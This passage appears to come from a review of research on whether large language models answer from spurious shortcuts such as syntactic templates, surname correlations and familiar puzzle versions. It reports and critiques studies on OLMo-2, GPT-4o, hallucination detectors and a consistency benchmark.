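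They define a pattern, or syntactic template, as a sequence of parts of speech, such as adverb, verb, proper noun, verb. To separate it from meaning, they rewrite each prompt in four ways:

| Version | Example | Keeps the pattern | Keeps the meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | "Where is Paris located?" | Yes | Yes |
| Synonym | "Whereabouts is Paris situated?" | Yes | Yes |
| Antonym | "Where is Paris undefined?" | Yes | No |
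| Disfluent | "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" | Yes | No |
| Paraphrase | "Can you tell me where to find Paris?" | No | Yes |

A model that answers "France" to the nonsense question may be responding to the pattern, or it may have memorized that Paris goes with France. To distinguish these, Shaib and colleagues put the same names into patterns from another subject, which they call the cross-domain condition. A model that memorized the pairs should still answer correctly when the pattern changes, but one that relies on a link between pattern and subject should not.

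In their controlled experiment, they fine-tuned the open model OLMo-2 on about 21,600 facts from Wikipedia. The facts covered 17 relations, such as a place's country or a person's occupation, and each relation had its own pattern. The wording was deliberately vague. For the country relation, it was that a place "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" its country. The table gives the percentage of facts that the instruction-tuned versions completed correctly:

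| Model size | Pattern from | Exact | Synonym | Antonym | Disfluent | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | Same domain | 93 | 91 | 90 | 24 | 53 |
| 1B | Other domain | 42 | 40 | 41 | 25 | 44 |
| 7B | Same domain | 92 | 91 | 90 | 22 | 75 |
| 7B | Other domain | 51 | 43 | 49 | 27 | 63 |
| 13B | Same domain | 94 | 93 | 93 | 13 | 84 |
| 13B | Other domain | 40 | 42 | 56 | 24 | 50 |

Replacing a domain's pattern with another domain's lowered the models' scores by 37 to 54 points in the first three versions, and larger models were no more resistant. OLMo-2 models without instruction tuning gave similar results. Within a domain, reversing the meaning with antonyms made almost no difference.

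The experiment shows that models easily learn to link patterns to subjects, but it is less clear that they learned anything wrong. The wording was so vague that the pattern was the main clue in the training data to which relation the model should complete. When "Catalonia" appeared in the pattern used for stating what kind of thing something is, the model output "province". Shaib and colleagues counted this as an error because the expected answer was "Spain", but "province" is close to what the model had been trained to output for that pattern.

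The low scores on the disfluent prompts also count against the idea that the models relied on the grammatical pattern alone. These nonsense prompts keep that pattern in full, so the models must have needed some of the words as well. One of the antonym prompts may not reverse the meaning, because a place said to "lack a superficial detachment" from its country is connected to it.

### The same test on GPT-4o and Llama 4

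Shaib and colleagues then tested finished models with tasks from FlanV2, an instruction-tuning collection that phrases each task in a fixed set of ways. One task was to judge the sentiment of tweets (Sentiment140), and another was natural language inference (E-SNLI, a version of SNLI with explanations). The table gives the percentage correct with same-domain and then other-domain patterns:

| Model | Tweets: synonym | Tweets: antonym | Inference: synonym | Inference: antonym |
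|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 85 → 48 | 46 → 33 | 61 → 46 | 35 → 29 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 → 44 | 50 → 44 | 53 → 22 | 58 → 41 |
| GPT-4o | 69 → 36 | 50 → 14 | 44 → 21 | 89 → 72 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 33 → 33 | 67 → 22 | 84 → 81 | 53 → 53 |

OLMo-2 and the two GPT-4o models did worse with other-domain patterns on both tasks. GPT-4o's score on a summarizing task also fell, from 81% to 38%, with synonyms. The abstract lists Llama 4 among the affected models, but Llama 4's inference scores hardly changed. The researchers interpret the declines as a sign of memorization.

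The way the researchers sorted the patterns weakens these results. They could not determine exactly which patterns each model had seen with which inputs, so they called a pattern "same-domain" if the model answered correctly with its exact wording and "other-domain" if it did not. A synonym prompt differs from the exact one by only a few words, so a model that answered the exact prompt correctly will tend to do better on the synonym prompt, whether or not it links patterns to subjects. The sorting method therefore accounts for some of the drop.

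The samples also seem to have been small, since all of Llama 4's same-domain scores on tweets are multiples of one sixth, which would fit as few as six prompts. GPT-4o did twice as well on inference with antonym prompts as with synonym prompts, which is hard to explain by any kind of understanding. The scoring may be partly responsible, because it searched each response for the correct label, so a confused response that mentioned all three labels would count as correct.

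Shaib and colleagues acknowledge that the GPT-4o and Llama 4 results are speculative, because nobody outside the companies knows whether those models were trained on FlanV2. They did not test reasoning models. The best evidence for the effect is the OLMo-2 experiment, in which they controlled the training. A convincing test of a finished model would sort the patterns by that model's actual training data, which is possible for OLMo-2 because its data are public.

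### Confident errors

A shortcut would be less harmful if the model gave some sign that it was guessing. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, tested whether methods for detecting hallucinations (confident false statements) can catch errors caused by spurious correlations. They invented 20,000 people and linked surnames to facts such as birth city. With probability ρ, a person's surname determined the fact, and otherwise they drew it at random. If there are K possible values, a guess from the surname is right with probability

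ρ + (1 − ρ)/K.

Some detectors that used signs of uncertainty in the model's output or its internal vectors worked well on small models trained on these profiles when ρ was 0. They became much worse as ρ rose to 0.9. Training the models to answer "I don't know" about unfamiliar people also worked less well as ρ rose. Larger models, with up to a billion weights, were no better.

The formula helps explain why. When ρ is 0.9, a guess from the surname is right more than 90% of the time, so high confidence is statistically reasonable. The errors occur on the few people who don't fit the pattern, and nothing in the model distinguishes them from the rest.

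Wang and colleagues tested real models on factual questions from SimpleQA. They estimated the strength of a correlation by how often the things named in the question and in the model's answer appear in the same Wikipedia articles. When GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and two smaller open models gave wrong answers, they were more confident and more likely to repeat the same answer over ten attempts if this overlap was high. On the two open models, most detectors did little better than chance in the group with the highest overlap.

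This is weaker evidence than the surname experiment, because the researchers could not control what the models had learned. Wrong answers with high overlap, such as the name of another member of the same band, may be closer to the truth and so harder for any method to detect. But the results are still a reason not to treat consistency as a sign of soundness, since a model that always follows the same shortcut will be very consistent.

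### Inconsistent answers to easy questions

The opposite inference, from inconsistency to a shortcut, is no safer. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 recent models on 544 easy questions, more than half of them with images. The questions form 136 families of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times. If c of the six answers were right, the chance that four of them picked at random are all right is

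C(c, 4) / C(6, 4),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. One wrong answer in six reduces this to a third. A model's score for a family is the product of these chances over its four questions.

The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but their average family score was 86%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest family score, 92.4%. Much of the drop occurs because a family score requires 16 correct answers in a row. A model with a 1% chance of a random slip on each answer would score 85% even if it used no shortcuts.

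Across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong all six times, so the errors were not all random. But when Kelly and colleagues had another language model classify the wrong answers, it attributed 73% to visual errors such as miscounting objects. In 40% of the cases it examined, the answer was off by one or had a single wrong element. These errors do not suggest that the models had learned the wrong rule.

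About 8% of the wrong answers look more like the result of a shortcut. In these, the model solved the familiar version of a puzzle and missed a changed detail, or accepted a false premise. This resembles attestation bias, since the model seems to have relied on what it had already learned over the text it was given. The researchers checked some of the labels by hand, but not systematically.

The questions can't show how often models fail in everyday use, because the researchers kept only those that at least one model had answered incorrectly. Individual volunteers also made mistakes, getting 90.8% of the original questions right without calculators or other tools. Nobody measured how consistent they would be over 16 answers.

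### Whether the old shortcuts have gone or moved

The evidence that large language models no longer use the old shortcuts is strongest for the lexical overlap heuristic. In tests by Yuan and colleagues, GPT-4 rejected at least 99% of the misleading lexical overlap pairs with every type of prompt and accepted at least 94% of the valid ones, which no crude rule about overlap could achieve. Contamination could explain some of this, but only if GPT-4 had learned one part of HANS much better than the others.

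Reasoning also appears to help on text tasks where the obvious answer is often wrong. Kelly and colleagues included tasks such as manipulating symbols by a rule while ignoring their usual meaning. The family score of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on the mathematical and rule-following questions rose from 55.1% with little reasoning to 97.5% with much more. On the vision questions, it rose by only three points.

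The claim that language models now use different shortcuts depends on tests where the misleading cue is a known fact, a familiar phrasing or a common association. HANS contains none of these cues, so a perfect score on it would not rule out shortcuts based on them. But most of the evidence from these tests comes from models released between 2022 and 2025, and the study of sentence patterns has serious flaws. The altered puzzles are the only evidence here from the models of late 2026, and they account for a small share of the errors on questions chosen to be misleading.

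Newly written pairs whose premises contradict known facts would test both claims together. "YouTube bought Google" implies "YouTube owns Google", although the second statement is false. "YouTube bought Google" does not imply "Google bought YouTube", although the second statement is true and uses the same words. A model that relied on either known facts or shared words would get the second pair wrong. A model that simply rejected every strange pair would get the first one wrong.
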